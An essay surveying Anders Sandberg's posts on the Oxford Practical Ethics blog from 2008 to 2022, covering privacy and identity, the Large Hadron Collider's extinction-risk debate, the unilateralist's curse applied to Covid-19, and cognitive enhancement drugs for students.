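# Anders Sandberg's posts on the Oxford Practical Ethics blog, from 2008

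## The blog, its author and the run of posts

Anders Sandberg is a Swedish researcher who trained in computational neuroscience, the modelling of brains on computers, and then spent most of his career among philosophers at the University of Oxford. Between early 2008 and autumn 2022 he wrote about 120 posts for Practical Ethics, a group blog on which Oxford ethicists comment on the news. The posts cover subjects as varied as brain drugs, particle colliders, killer robots, DNA databases, internet pseudonyms and ice cream made from breast milk. Most are short and written for general readers, though many address questions that Sandberg also researched.

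### Sandberg and the Future of Humanity Institute

Sandberg came to Oxford in 2006, after his doctorate, to work at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which dates from 2003. For about a year he worked there on ENHANCE, an EU-funded project on the ethics of improving human abilities. He then moved to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had set up in 2005 to study humanity's long-run prospects. Foresight Institute's profile, *Anders Sandberg*, lists his subjects at FHI as the management of unlikely but very damaging risks, the capabilities of future technologies, and "very long-range futures". He remained a research associate of the Uehiro Centre.

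FHI and the Uehiro Centre were in the same philosophy faculty, shared offices and had a joint project. FHI's final report, published when the institute closed, lists Practical Ethics among the outlets where its members wrote. But the blog belonged to the Uehiro Centre, and Sandberg was one of many contributors.

Several ideas in common use at FHI recur in his posts. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. Examples are an engineered virus that kills everyone and a worldwide tyranny that can never be overthrown. Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. A precaution with one chance in a thousand of saving 10,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of ten lives. By this measure, a remote chance of an enormous loss can matter more than a likely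 small one. Cognitive enhancement means using drugs, devices or other means to improve memory, attention or reasoning in healthy people, as when a student takes the narcolepsy drug modafinil to revise for an exam.

Enhancement was FHI's early subject. In a survey published in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2009, Bostrom and Sandberg described the methods then available or expected, and related them to authenticity, the good life, the role of medicine and the problems of regulation. This work wound down from about 2010, and artificial intelligence became one of the institute's main subjects from 2011. Sandberg's profiles may reflect this change. An older one, Center for the Study of Bioethics' *Anders Sandberg*, lists the social and ethical issues of human enhancement among his research topics, while the Foresight Institute's otherwise similar list omits them.

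By FHI's own account, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and closed the institute in April 2024. Sandberg has continued to work on very large and very distant questions since then. In 2026 he spoke at a Foresight Institute meeting in Britain about how fast people could build a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors around a star that would capture most of its light. The Foresight Institute also hosts a talk by him on AI and the future of human autonomy.

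### A blog on the news

The blog started shortly before Sandberg began writing for it. On 21 November 2007, the Uehiro Centre's administrator sent out a notice, *new ethics blog announced* (Wood, 2007), which promised ethical analysis of the news at least once a day for a trial month. Contributors were to come from the Uehiro Centre, a programme on the ethics of the new biosciences, and FHI. Early items dealt with monkey cloning, brain imaging, obesity and home medical tests. In April 2008 Sandberg was still calling the blog "Ethical Perspectives on the News", a name that describes the usual post well. A post usually links to a news item, raises a question and gives an argument of a few hundred words, with space for comments underneath.

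In a typical post from the spring of 2008, in *Anders Sandberg's Posts*, Sandberg asked what people are allowed to do to plants. Swiss law had begun to require plant biotechnologists to state in their grant applications how they respected the dignity of plants, and the federal ethics committee had issued guidelines on what this meant. Sandberg thought the guidelines made a confusing rule more confusing and helped neither people nor plants.

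He did not always keep to the pattern. One Christmas post is a dialogue in which Aristotle drinks mulled wine while Kant wraps jars of homemade mustard. Another opens with a parable about a smith who makes a dangerous tool and leaves off the guard because the customers did not ask for one. After appearing on the BBC radio programme *The Moral Maze* in 2013, Sandberg complained that the panel had attacked his transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits) when the topic was supposed to be genetics and education, and he posted what he would have argued "if there had been time". Around ten posts start from stories in the Swedish press, including the arrest of a hospital doctor over a dying infant's painkillers and the dispute over the gender-neutral pronoun "hen".

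The blog has continued since FHI closed and since the Uehiro Centre became the Uehiro Oxford Institute on 1 October 2024. In June 2026 it published a discussion by four researchers of a British plan to keep romantic chatbots from under-18s. It now carries more prize essays, event reports and pieces republished from elsewhere. But the older style of post was still familiar enough in 2025 for the blog to run a trial series in which language models picked a news story and wrote a post in that style, followed by some human commentary.

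### About 120 posts in fourteen years

The archive pages list about 120 posts under Sandberg's name, including a handful that he wrote with colleagues such as Julian Savulescu, then the Uehiro Centre's director. The listings have a gap in the middle of 2008, so the true number may be somewhat higher. Sandberg's best-known early post, on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, dates from about the start of April 2008. He had already written posts on radio tags and on same-sex genetic parents. Both are undated, but the blog launched in November 2007, so they appeared within the five months before the collider post.

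Sandberg posted often at first and less over time. One of the oldest archive pages holds nine posts from about two months of 2008, while the nine on the newest page span 2016 to 2022. Judging by the news stories he discusses, he wrote around twenty posts a year in 2008 and 2009, a dozen or so a year from 2011 to 2013, perhaps six a year in 2015 and 2016, and about six more after that. The last, from autumn 2022, is about machine-made art.

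The decline was well under way before the freeze of 2020, so FHI's troubles with its faculty cannot explain it. Sandberg was also writing elsewhere, and some of what he might once have written for Practical Ethics may have gone to other places first. Several later entries are cross-posts. One, on a court case about freezing a dying girl's body, first appeared on his personal blog, and another, on reviving the brain-dead, first appeared at *The Conversation*, a site where academics write for the public.

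The table sorts a sample of titles, some of them shortened, by subject and period.

| Subject | 2008–2010 (about 58 posts) | 2011–2013 (about 37) | 2014–2022 (about 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement, reproduction, biotechnology | *The perfect cognition enhancer*; *Hunger for long life* | *Ban the beets?*; *Knowing is half the battle* | *Dogs on drugs*; *Strange brew* |
| Catastrophes | *Extinction Risks and Particle Physics*; *Inviting invasion* | *Ferretting out fearsome flu*; *Live from the shooting gallery* | *Petrov Day*; *The goodness of being multi-planetary* |
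| Robots and algorithms | *Four… three… two… one…* | *Terminator studies*; *Cry havoc* | *Don't write evil algorithms*; *Sex and death among the robots* |
| Privacy, identity, censorship | *Sometimes justice wears a mask*; *Precrime in Camden* | *The nym wars*; *The censor and the eavesdropper* | *Hide your face?*; *DNA papers, please* |
| Evidence and expertise | *Speaking truth to power*; *Diluted evidence* | *Spin city*; *Polygraphs* | *Confirmation bias* |
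| Law, sex, family, culture | *Intuitive pirates*; *Ecclesiastical gaydar* | *Linguistic social engineering?*; *The last sweet years* | *Limiting the damage from cultures in collision* |

The categories overlap. A 2009 post on the UK Borders Agency, which was looking into DNA and isotope tests to establish where asylum seekers came from, is about privacy, evidence and border law. In it Sandberg listed other technologies he had already criticised on the blog: lie detectors that analyse the voice, brain scans as proof of guilt, ethics software for military robots, pre-emptive DNA testing and electronic voting machines. He complained each time that such devices might work one day, but governments bought them long before anyone had carefully shown that they did, partly because enthusiastic researchers and salesmen made it hard to tell a proven method from a theoretical possibility.

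### Privacy, pseudonyms and databases

About twenty posts, roughly one in six, deal with who may watch, name or record whom. The earliest, *I'm Not a Number; I'm a Human Being*, sets out a position that Sandberg returned to for years. He starts from a suggestion by two Swedish Olympic champions, Carolina Klüft and Stefan Holm, that elite athletes might have a duty to carry implanted chips or GPS transmitters so that anti-doping officials could find them. The chips are radio-frequency tags, which send a unique number to a nearby reader and usually hold no personal information.

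Sandberg thought the tags could identify patients with dementia or an unconscious mountain climber, and help join up medical records scattered across many databases. They might even give athletes more freedom, because the rules at the time made athletes report their movements three weeks ahead, which Sweden did not require of nuclear plant workers or senior military staff. But someone with the right equipment could imitate a tag's signal or follow its wearer around a building.

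Some American states were then passing laws to keep implants voluntary. Sandberg doubted that this would be enough, since an athlete who refused a tag would fall under suspicion. He also thought a ban would achieve little, because phones, clothing tags and biometric recognition could identify people just as well. Total anonymity would let people commit crimes without consequence, but total identification would deprive battered wives, whistleblowers and people with stigmatising illnesses of a protection they need. He wanted to protect people's ability to change personas. Someone could be a patient in hospital and a named citizen most of the time, but nobody in particular at a masquerade or when talking to a journalist about government wrongdoing. He therefore thought tags should be removable, easy to turn off and, ideally, able to broadcast different identities in different settings.

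Sandberg's own reasoning reveals a weakness in the proposal. If social pressure can defeat a right to refuse the tag, it can also defeat a right to switch it off, since an athlete who switches it off for an evening looks no less suspect than one who never wore it. Sandberg partly addressed this by adding that sport had gone too far in treating athletes as "possibly criminal bodies" with no private life, and that human rights called for easier treatment. But that would require the institution to change how it treats athletes, which no tag design can ensure.

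Sandberg returned to the case for several identities in 2009, when *The Times* unmasked "Night Jack", a police officer whose anonymous blog had won an Orwell Prize, and a judge held that blogging was essentially a public activity. Sandberg asked whether it was really in the public interest to know who every blogger is. In 2011 Google+, Google's social network, began suspending accounts that it believed were not under legal names. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had already called having two identities "an example of a lack of integrity". Sandberg asked whether anyone can live a human life with just one, and suggested that what form online identity would take might be the biggest political issue of the year, ahead of national debts and the Arab Spring. That was an overstatement at the time, but it shows how much weight he gave to an idea he had first raised when writing about radio tags.

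DNA databases raised a different problem, because people cannot remove their genomes. British police held an estimated 5.3 million profiles in 2009, about 850,000 of them from people without any conviction, and an officer had alleged that police in the London borough of Camden were targeting youngsters to get samples before they offended. Sandberg asked whether this made sense even as crime prevention. He raised much the same question in 2016 about Kuwait's plan to collect DNA from every citizen, resident and visitor, with the stated aim of fighting terrorism. He asked how it would help to have a suicide bomber's DNA after an attack. He thought the data was more likely to be used for paternity testing, in a country with strict adultery laws, and in disputes over citizenship, which passes through the father. Between these two posts, he wrote one on commercial gene testing, prompted by a friend's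 experience. He pointed to the new problems that arise once very many customers can compare results, whereas most ethicists had worried about what customers might learn about their own health.

His posts on censorship and state surveillance are mostly about oversight. When British internet providers blocked a Wikipedia page in 2008 over an album cover, Sandberg was most interested in the fact that the blacklist came from an industry-sponsored body, with no public authority behind the decision. In a post of about 2012, he took up the writer Cory Doctorow's point that censorship now depends on surveillance, because a system can only block forbidden pages if it checks which pages people try to reach. After Edward Snowden disclosed mass monitoring by American intelligence in June 2013, Sandberg rejected the usual framing of security against freedom and wrote that the battle was "secrecy versus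 openness". In his view, people had reasonable doubts about whether anyone was supervising the agencies properly, and secrecy made those doubts worse. Later that year he added that the particular techniques mattered less to him than the official denials that the disclosures had proved false, since democracies and markets both need some trust.

Sandberg still thought openness left some questions unresolved. In 2012 staff at a Paris McDonald's objected to the engineer Steve Mann's camera glasses, and Sandberg used the case to ask what should happen when one person in a room can record and the others cannot.

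### The posts beside FHI's agenda

Sandberg's posts on enhancement became less frequent at about the same time as FHI's work on it. About fourteen posts up to the end of 2010 concern improving healthy minds and bodies or lengthening lives, and by early that year he was joking that he had discussed students' use of enhancers "ad nauseam". From 2011 on there are about four, on odder cases such as beetroot juice for cyclists and drugs for football referees.

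The move to artificial intelligence is much harder to find in the posts. Sandberg posted on autonomous weapons in 2009, before AI was a main subject at FHI, but only about six of the roughly 64 posts from 2011 onwards are on AI or robots, and most of those deal with machines already on sale or close to it. Posts on dangers to humanity as a whole did become more common. There were two before 2011, on the collider and on beaming advertisements to aliens, and about ten from late 2011 onwards, prompted by laboratory-made bird flu, an asteroid, a false missile alarm in 1983 and, in 2020, Covid-19. Sandberg's posts therefore shifted towards large risks, as FHI's work did, but mostly through subjects in biology and astronomy.

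The privacy posts cluster around events in the news: WikiLeaks in 2010, the dispute over real names in 2011 and Snowden in 2013. FHI's programme does not explain them. A writer who responded to the news would have had plenty to write about in those years, whatever his institute was studying.

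## Small chances of catastrophe: the particle collider and the pandemic

In the spring of 2008 the Large Hadron Collider, the world's biggest particle accelerator, was a few months from starting up at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Opponents had just sued in the United States to halt preparations until someone reassessed its safety. They feared that its collisions might create a miniature black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical speck of matter that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself. A third fear was vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Physicists were very certain that none of this would happen. Sandberg (2008), in *Extinction Risks and Particle Physics*, asked how certain anyone needed to be when humanity's survival was at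 stake.

### From the moon to expected value

Sandberg thought the most convincing reason for calm was that the moon still exists. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting it for billions of years, often with far more energy than the collider's 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts). If such collisions could collapse planets, the solar system should be littered with black holes and strange matter.

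He then found a flaw in this argument. An imploding moon would probably give off enough radiation to kill everything on Earth, so nobody would survive to report it. Even if such disasters were common across the universe, a few planets would escape by luck. Only their inhabitants would be alive to see an intact moon and conclude, from evidence just like humanity's, that the universe is safe.

To get round this, Sandberg used a method based on when the Earth formed, which Bostrom had worked out with the physicist Max Tegmark in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). If something regularly sterilises whole regions of space, most observers will find themselves on planets that formed early, before many regions had been sterilised. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom used estimates of how fast habitable planets have formed over cosmic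 history to calculate how unlikely such a late date would be at each rate of catastrophe. They ruled out a rate above about one per billion years with 99.9% confidence. An earlier safety report had suggested that nature triggers such events at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator would, so they put the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

Sandberg told his readers that the bound did not depend on the kind of disaster, which overstated what his argument showed. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent had pointed out in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that a black hole or an asteroid can destroy a planet only once the planet exists. If old and young planets then face the same yearly danger, an observer cannot infer the size of that danger from a late formation date. The reasoning does work for vacuum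 decay, which would also stop planets from forming later in the same region. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes, and their revised version needs the formation date only for vacuum decay. For black holes and strangelets, they relied mainly on the survival of other planets and of very old stars. Kent also objected to calling a risk of one in a trillion a year "reassuringly small" when the event would kill everyone and prevent all future generations.

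Sandberg expected some readers to reject any avoidable chance of destroying the world, however small. He answered them with a calculation, the original version of which he credited to Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI. Suppose that N people exist and that each life is worth one unit. If the collider stays off, the total value is N. If it runs, there is a chance p that everyone dies and the total falls to zero, and a chance 1 − p that every life becomes X times as good. The expected value of running it is therefore (1 − p) × N × X. This is more than N when

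X > 1/(1 − p)

If p is one in a billion, X has to exceed about 1.000000001, so the collider would need to make life better by only about one part in a billion. Sandberg thought particle physics had probably done that already, through electronics, medical imaging and above all the World Wide Web, which began at CERN as a way of managing information.

Because N cancels out, the answer is the same whether we count only the people alive now or everyone who will ever live. The only way Sandberg saw to avoid this conclusion was to give human survival a special value, either far greater than that of all human lives combined or different in kind. He warned that such a value would tend to overshadow concern for individual people.

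### The replies on the blog

N cancels only if the people who stand to lose are also the people who stand to gain, and readers soon challenged this assumption. A commenter whom Sandberg addresses as Pablo imagined a trillion lives at any given time for the next trillion years, and doubted that one experiment would make all those people better off on average. The benefits might fade like ripples in a pond. If only one in a million of the people who would otherwise live gets any benefit, the improvement in their lives has to be about a thousandth, instead of a billionth, to justify the experiment. Sandberg agreed that fading benefits would strengthen the case against the experiment a good deal, but suggested that basic knowledge might be an exception, since Pythagoras' theorem has not become less useful with age.

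Another reader thought Sandberg had posed the wrong choice. CERN could run the collider now or after thinking harder about the risks, the reader argued, and a delay would hardly affect people in the far future. A later commenter suggested waiting "a decade or five" and wanted physicists to also collect more data in that time. Sandberg never directly answered the case for delay. He came closest when he observed that the experiments physicists need in order to learn about the risk also add to it. That is a reason to doubt that thought alone would settle the matter, but it doesn't address the proposal to collect more data.

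Nicholas Shackel, a philosopher who also posted on the blog, first calculated in a comment that the collider would have to more than double all the goodness in the world to be worth the risk, however small the risk was. Sandberg replied that by this reasoning even a perfectly safe act would have to double the world's goodness to be justifiable. Shackel realized that he had counted the total twice, withdrew the figure and arrived at Sandberg's formula.

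In *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on*, Shackel (2008) then used the formula to argue against running the collider. He took the chance of disaster to be one in a billion for each week of running. A week's running would then have to raise the total of all present and future goodness by more than a billionth, and Shackel thought it would not. He also denied that a positive expected value is enough. A coin toss that would either destroy everything or more than double all goodness can have a positive expected value, yet few people would think it right to toss the coin. Lastly, he proposed that nobody should ever take an avoidable risk of destroying everything.

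Sandberg considered the argument about weekly benefits the most viable of these, but repeated that CERN might have done that much good. Shackel's argument was stronger, because he was asking what one more week of collisions would add, whereas the web came out of a large laboratory's need to manage its information.

Against the other two arguments, Sandberg replied that every act carries some tiny chance of ending the world, perhaps through a freak quantum event or the appearance of a deadly virus. The chance is presumably higher for acts that are new or that affect the whole planet, so a ban on all such risks would rule out trying to cure a disease. This reply counts against a total ban, but it doesn't answer the coin-toss argument, since someone can refuse to stake the world on a coin and still accept one chance in a billion. Sandberg seems to have half accepted this, because under his own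 post he called the argument "pretty good". *My adventures in demonology*, a post on his personal blog, returns to the question of how small a risk has to be before people may ignore it.

Shackel gave up the total ban and argued instead that people should avoid known hazards of total destruction when nobody can say how probable they are. Sandberg was not sure what "known" meant. He said he could spend an evening inventing disasters in imaginary theories of physics, which would add to the known hazards without teaching him anything. Shackel answered that a known hazard is one that nobody can rule out, and that disagreement among informed physicists was enough to make the collider one.

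### When the calculation itself may be wrong

In *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, Ord (2008) questioned whether anyone should use the official probabilities at all. He noted that the published estimate of about one in 50 million for a destructive strangelet assumed the underlying physics was right. Physicists of the 1880s would have said there was no chance that an experiment could bend space and time. Their theory had only a few loose ends, whereas physicists in 2008 already knew that relativity and quantum mechanics did not fit together for tiny objects that are very dense or very fast, which is what the collider would produce. Ord concluded that nobody could calculate the real chance precisely, but that it was clearly higher than the stated one.

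Sandberg asked in a comment what a better assessment would contain. He could think of four methods: calculating from current theory, calculating only from thoroughly tested physics, inferring limits from the survival of objects in space, and reasoning from the observer's own position, as Tegmark and Bostrom had. Ord replied that he wanted CERN to be honest about how far its numbers could be trusted and to ask scientists to challenge them. Sandberg called Ord's point "simple but important" in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (15 April 2008). He still thought people would in practice have to muddle on, a bit cautiously, guided largely by past experience. He took some comfort from the lack of disasters at the Brookhaven accelerator in the United States, although his own argument about lucky survivors applies there too.

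That October Ord and Sandberg, with their FHI colleague Rafaela Hillerbrand, put the objection into a formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, started from the fact that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full chance has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

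They illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose a report gives the chance of catastrophe as one in a billion, but its readers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed adds a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, roughly a thousand times the report's figure. In Sandberg's test from April, the benefit needed to justify the collider would rise from a billionth to a millionth.

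Ord and colleagues thought one in a thousand was, if anything, an optimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. One statistical study of biomedical papers had implied that between one and ten in every thousand would face retraction if all journals got as much scrutiny as the best. They also sorted the ways in which an argument can fail:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within.
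- **Model:** the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left out the decay of one kind of lithium. They predicted four to eight megatons and got 15.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Sandberg had supplied an example of his own that April. A commenter asked whether anyone had worked out how often collisions would produce dangerous particles slow enough for the Earth to capture. Sandberg did the calculation on the spot and warned that the chance he had made a mistake was "relatively high". He had made one, converting 14 TeV to about 2.2 billionths of a joule instead of about 2.2 millionths.

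For the collider, the three authors worked backwards from the number of deaths people might tolerate. A disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is seriously flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster if this one is flawed must be under 0.15%. They knew of no good argument for so low a figure, and concluded that the current safety report should not be the final word.

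The conclusion depends heavily on that last quantity, because a machine can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. Ord and colleagues admitted that they had very little idea what the figure should be, and in effect asked the collider's defenders to show that it was low. They also praised the newest study of black holes for offering three lines of defence, all of which would have to fail for there to be danger. The study argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

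Sandberg's own paper faced the objection he had made in reply to Shackel, that if no argument for safety is certain, perhaps nobody may even drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues answered that nobody can describe a plausible way for a falling pencil to end the world, so holding on to it seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel out. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought something similar might be true of the collider. In *Better safe than sorry* (2008), he demanded that CERN switch it on at once, in case aliens arrived, found that humans had not yet produced a Higgs boson and enslaved them for being so primitive. He explained in the comments that critics were ignoring the chance of destruction if the collider stayed off. He agreed that running it was riskier if only immediate destruction counted, but had no idea which choice was riskier over the period to 2100.

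The blog exchange and the paper are close in time and content. Ord's post contains the paper's central idea, and his request for scientists to challenge the safety case reappears in the paper as a "red" team of devil's advocates. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) printed a photograph of his whiteboard from April 2008 beside a summary of the paper. That month he was estimating how fast strangelets and black holes would grow inside planets, while also arguing about the physics on the blog. But the paper does not cite the posts, and Ord had given Sandberg the risk-benefit argument before the first post appeared. The posts and the paper probably came out of the same conversations at FHI, and no document shows that the posts led to the paper.

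Sandberg's emphasis changed between April and October. In April he argued that a one-in-a-billion risk might well be worth taking. On 9 September, the day before the collider's first test, Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković (2008) used the collider to introduce their article *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?*, writing, "If you're reading this afterwards, the Earth survived." By October he had joined Ord and colleagues in arguing that nobody should take a figure like one in a billion at face value. The *Journal of Risk Research* published their paper in March 2010.

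### The unilateralist's curse and going to work with a cough

Shackel had also complained that the physicists had no right to make this decision for everyone else. The collider was a single machine, but often many people can each cause the same harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses such cases. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 to hunt and to remind him of home. Many other people could have done this and did not, but one person was enough, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

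In their model, everyone wants what is best for all and acts only if the act looks beneficial, but each person's estimate contains a random error. If the act is in fact harmful and each of N people independently has a chance p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 5%, that chance is 5% for one person, 40% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The group acts too often, even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic member's estimate determines whether the act happens.

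People who know this can correct for it by acting only when the benefit looks clearly large. In one version of the model, where the typical error is one unit, a person deciding alone should act on any estimated benefit above zero. The best cut-off rises to 0.54 with two people and 1 with four.

In *Pandemic Ethics* (March 2020), Sandberg applied this to office workers. He estimated his own chance of dying if he caught Covid-19 at about 0.4%, but he could easily pass it to people at much greater risk. Going to the office counts as the "action" here, even if staying at home feels more unusual, because one infected person at work is enough to expose the others. Everyone who wakes up with a cough has to guess whether it matters. In a tiny office they may all guess correctly, but in a giant multinational somebody will almost certainly guess wrong. He concluded that as the group they could infect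 grows, workers should demand stronger reasons for going in and stay at home with milder symptoms. Sandberg credited the AI researcher Owain Evans with pointing out this use of the paper.

He did not expect individuals to manage this alone. He thought employers should make it common knowledge that staying at home is the right thing to do, so that nobody has to wonder what the boss thinks. They should not punish people for calling in sick, and unpaid sick leave should not force ill people back to work. Sandberg described himself as a "minarchist libertarian", someone who wants only a minimal state, but he thought the public should support testing, since Americans who faced a large bill for a test might go without one.

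The 2016 paper also leans towards institutions. Under its principle of conformity, people in these situations should make themselves less likely to act alone, for instance by deferring to existing laws or a majority vote. The paper includes an awkward case against the principle, that of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against doing so. The case is especially awkward for Sandberg, who had defended whistleblowers' anonymity on the blog since its first months. He and his co-authors replied that the vote might properly include outsiders, who could have wanted the leak, and that people may remember successful unilateral acts more readily than failures. They also allowed that the principle could make things worse where a group is already too timid.

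Sandberg noted in the post itself that the pandemic differs from the model in that staying at home also protects the person who stays. He listed other differences in *Obligatory Covid-19 blogging* (2020), on his personal site, where he compared his post with a letter by the risk writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb and Joseph Norman. In the model, one person's mistake causes the whole harm at once, whereas an infection multiplies from person to person. An epidemic also involves the entire population instead of a small group of equally well-informed people, and many people have poor incentives because others bear much of the harm from their choices.

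Although these differences weaken the comparison, they give people more reason to stay at home when sick. If one sick colleague coming in were enough to cause all the harm, a careful person in a careless firm of a hundred would achieve almost nothing by staying at home, since somebody else would nearly always come in sick. In an epidemic, each additional infected person can start new chains of infection, so staying at home helps whatever the others do. In *COVID-19*, Taleb and Norman gave much the same advice on the basis of contagion, without relying on the curse.

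### Mars and the memory of the pandemic

Two other posts deal with preparing for catastrophes. In *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, Sandberg (2016) defended Elon Musk's wish to settle Mars as insurance against extinction, which *The Economist* had called "claptrap". He thought a refuge on Mars might help even against dangers nobody had yet thought of, but was unsure it was the best use of the money. One commenter objected that Earth after a nuclear war would still be a paradise compared with Mars, and Sandberg replied that the sealed habitats needed on Mars could also serve as refuges on Earth. In March 2020, in a second post headed *Pandemic ethics*, he worried that people would forget Covid-19 as quickly as they had forgotten the influenza of 1918. He predicted that if distancing worked, people would decide the danger had been hype, as many did after engineers fixed the Y2K bug.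 He argued for a duty to record what each country tried, including whatever later proved embarrassing, and to build monuments that would be hard to ignore.

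## Human enhancement and biotechnology

In 2008 Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences reported that healthy people were increasingly taking drugs for narcolepsy, ADHD and Alzheimer's disease to improve their memory and concentration. It recommended legislation against misuse and raised the possibility of urine tests in schools and universities. Savulescu, Bostrom, Sandberg and the ethicist Mark Sheehan each responded in the blog post *Brain Boosting and Cheating in Exams*.

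Savulescu noted that students have long relied on coffee and nicotine, and wanted proper research on healthy users before anyone made policy. Bostrom asked whether a brief gain on a laboratory task leads to better work over the years. He also complained that funders and regulators organise medicine around disease. As a result, scientists have to disguise enhancement research as research on an illness, and healthy people need a diagnosis to get the drugs. Sheehan asked whether pills differ morally from other advantages. Steady study teaches persistence, so a pill might undermine part of the purpose of education. But parents pay large fees for private schooling to give their children an advantage, and people rarely call that cheating.

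Sandberg, who had first come to Oxford to work on enhancement, based his answer on the purpose of education. If students are competing for grades, the drugs are like doping because they give users an unfair advantage, and nobody gains if everyone takes them. If students are there to learn, schools should encourage any safe drug that helps. If education prepares people for life, students need practice at solving problems in poor conditions, but they also need to learn to use the tools available. He added that the theorems of the mathematician Paul Erdős are no less brilliant because Erdős took amphetamines. The philosopher Rebecca Roache quoted this remark in *Enhancement and Cheating* (2008) when arguing that achievement plausibly matters more than a level playing field where the main purpose is to advance knowledge.

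Sandberg did not expect much from cognitive enhancement drugs. They typically improved scores on particular psychological tests by 10–20%, and he thought software and skill in searching online could probably do far more. He preferred medical supervision of their use to trying to suppress it, and suspected that research showing which drugs did not work would deter students more than urine tests would.

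### Study drugs and the purpose of study

In February 2010 Sandberg extended the argument in *Cognitive enhancers*, a response to a talk by Barbara Sahakian, a neuropsychologist at Cambridge. Sahakian worried that the drugs were unfair and coercive. In Varsity's *Student use of ‘smart drugs’ should be investigated, says Cambridge professor*, she reports that students think using the drugs is cheating and feel pressure to take them against their wishes.

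In response to concerns about unfairness, Sandberg argued that the drugs were cheap and that governments could subsidise them. The main divide would then be between students who chose to take them and those who chose not to. He compared this to believers who refuse to study on holy days, since nobody thinks their atheist classmates compete unfairly by studying all week or should have to take days off. Some students would have to abstain because of side effects. Sandberg compared them to dyslexic students, who need help but whose difficulties are no reason to abolish reading-heavy courses.

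The comparison with the believer leaves out the risk to health. An extra day in the library doesn't harm the atheist, but a student who declines a drug may be avoiding a risk that competitors have accepted. The comparison with dyslexia works only if universities can offer equivalent help to students who cannot tolerate the drugs, and Sandberg did not suggest any.

Sandberg replied that coercion means making people act against their will, and nobody was doing this to students. They had gained an option, although it left them worse off if they refused it. He was right that this was not coercion, but the students' complaint is the same whatever we call it.

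*Is the use of modafinil, a pharmacological cognitive enhancer, cheating?* (Porsdam Mann, de Lora Deltoro et al., 2018) presents survey evidence on how much pressure students feel to take enhancers. Among more than 6,000 Swiss students, 9.8% of those who had used enhancers mentioned competitive pressure and 2.8% mentioned other people's use. In another survey, students were more willing to take an imaginary enhancer if at least half their peers were taking it. Pressure was therefore low at the time, but would probably grow as more people used the drugs.

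The same paper compares two imaginary universities. In one, academics who nap get more done, and their colleagues feel pushed into napping. In the other, academics work up to 20 hours a day, and those who refuse lose their jobs. Only the second case justifies a ban, because the practice is harmful and nobody can realistically refuse. This comparison is more useful to a university than Sandberg's definition because it shows that the university needs to find out how much harm a drug does and how much a student loses by refusing it.

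Sandberg then asked whether students study to learn or to outrank each other. If they study to learn, enhancers are good even when some students abstain, because people understand more overall. If they study for rank, the ranking should reflect something relevant, such as academic skill, and enhancers are a problem if they make rank depend more on money or willingness to take drugs. Sandberg wondered whether this willingness was irrelevant, since academic skill might one day include using enhancers well. But he conceded that the drugs might bias the competition too much to be allowed, or do too much damage to students' trust that everyone is following the same rules. He thought restricting the drugs might be reasonable if universities could not change, but he would have preferred universities to make assessment more individual and less competitive.

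That concession matters a great deal, because universities not only teach students but also tell employers and graduate schools what each student is good at. A commenter on the post worried that a short-acting drug would make grades misleading. Someone, apparently Sandberg, replied that students could take the drug while studying, since they would retain what they learned, and that grades could depend on performance over a longer period. This answer works better for knowledge than for concentration, because an employer who reads a degree as a sign of steady attention will be disappointed if the graduate stops taking the pills. The problem may also be smaller than either of them assumed, since as late as 2018 Porsdam Mann and colleagues knew of no study that had directly tested whether such drugs raise academic marks.

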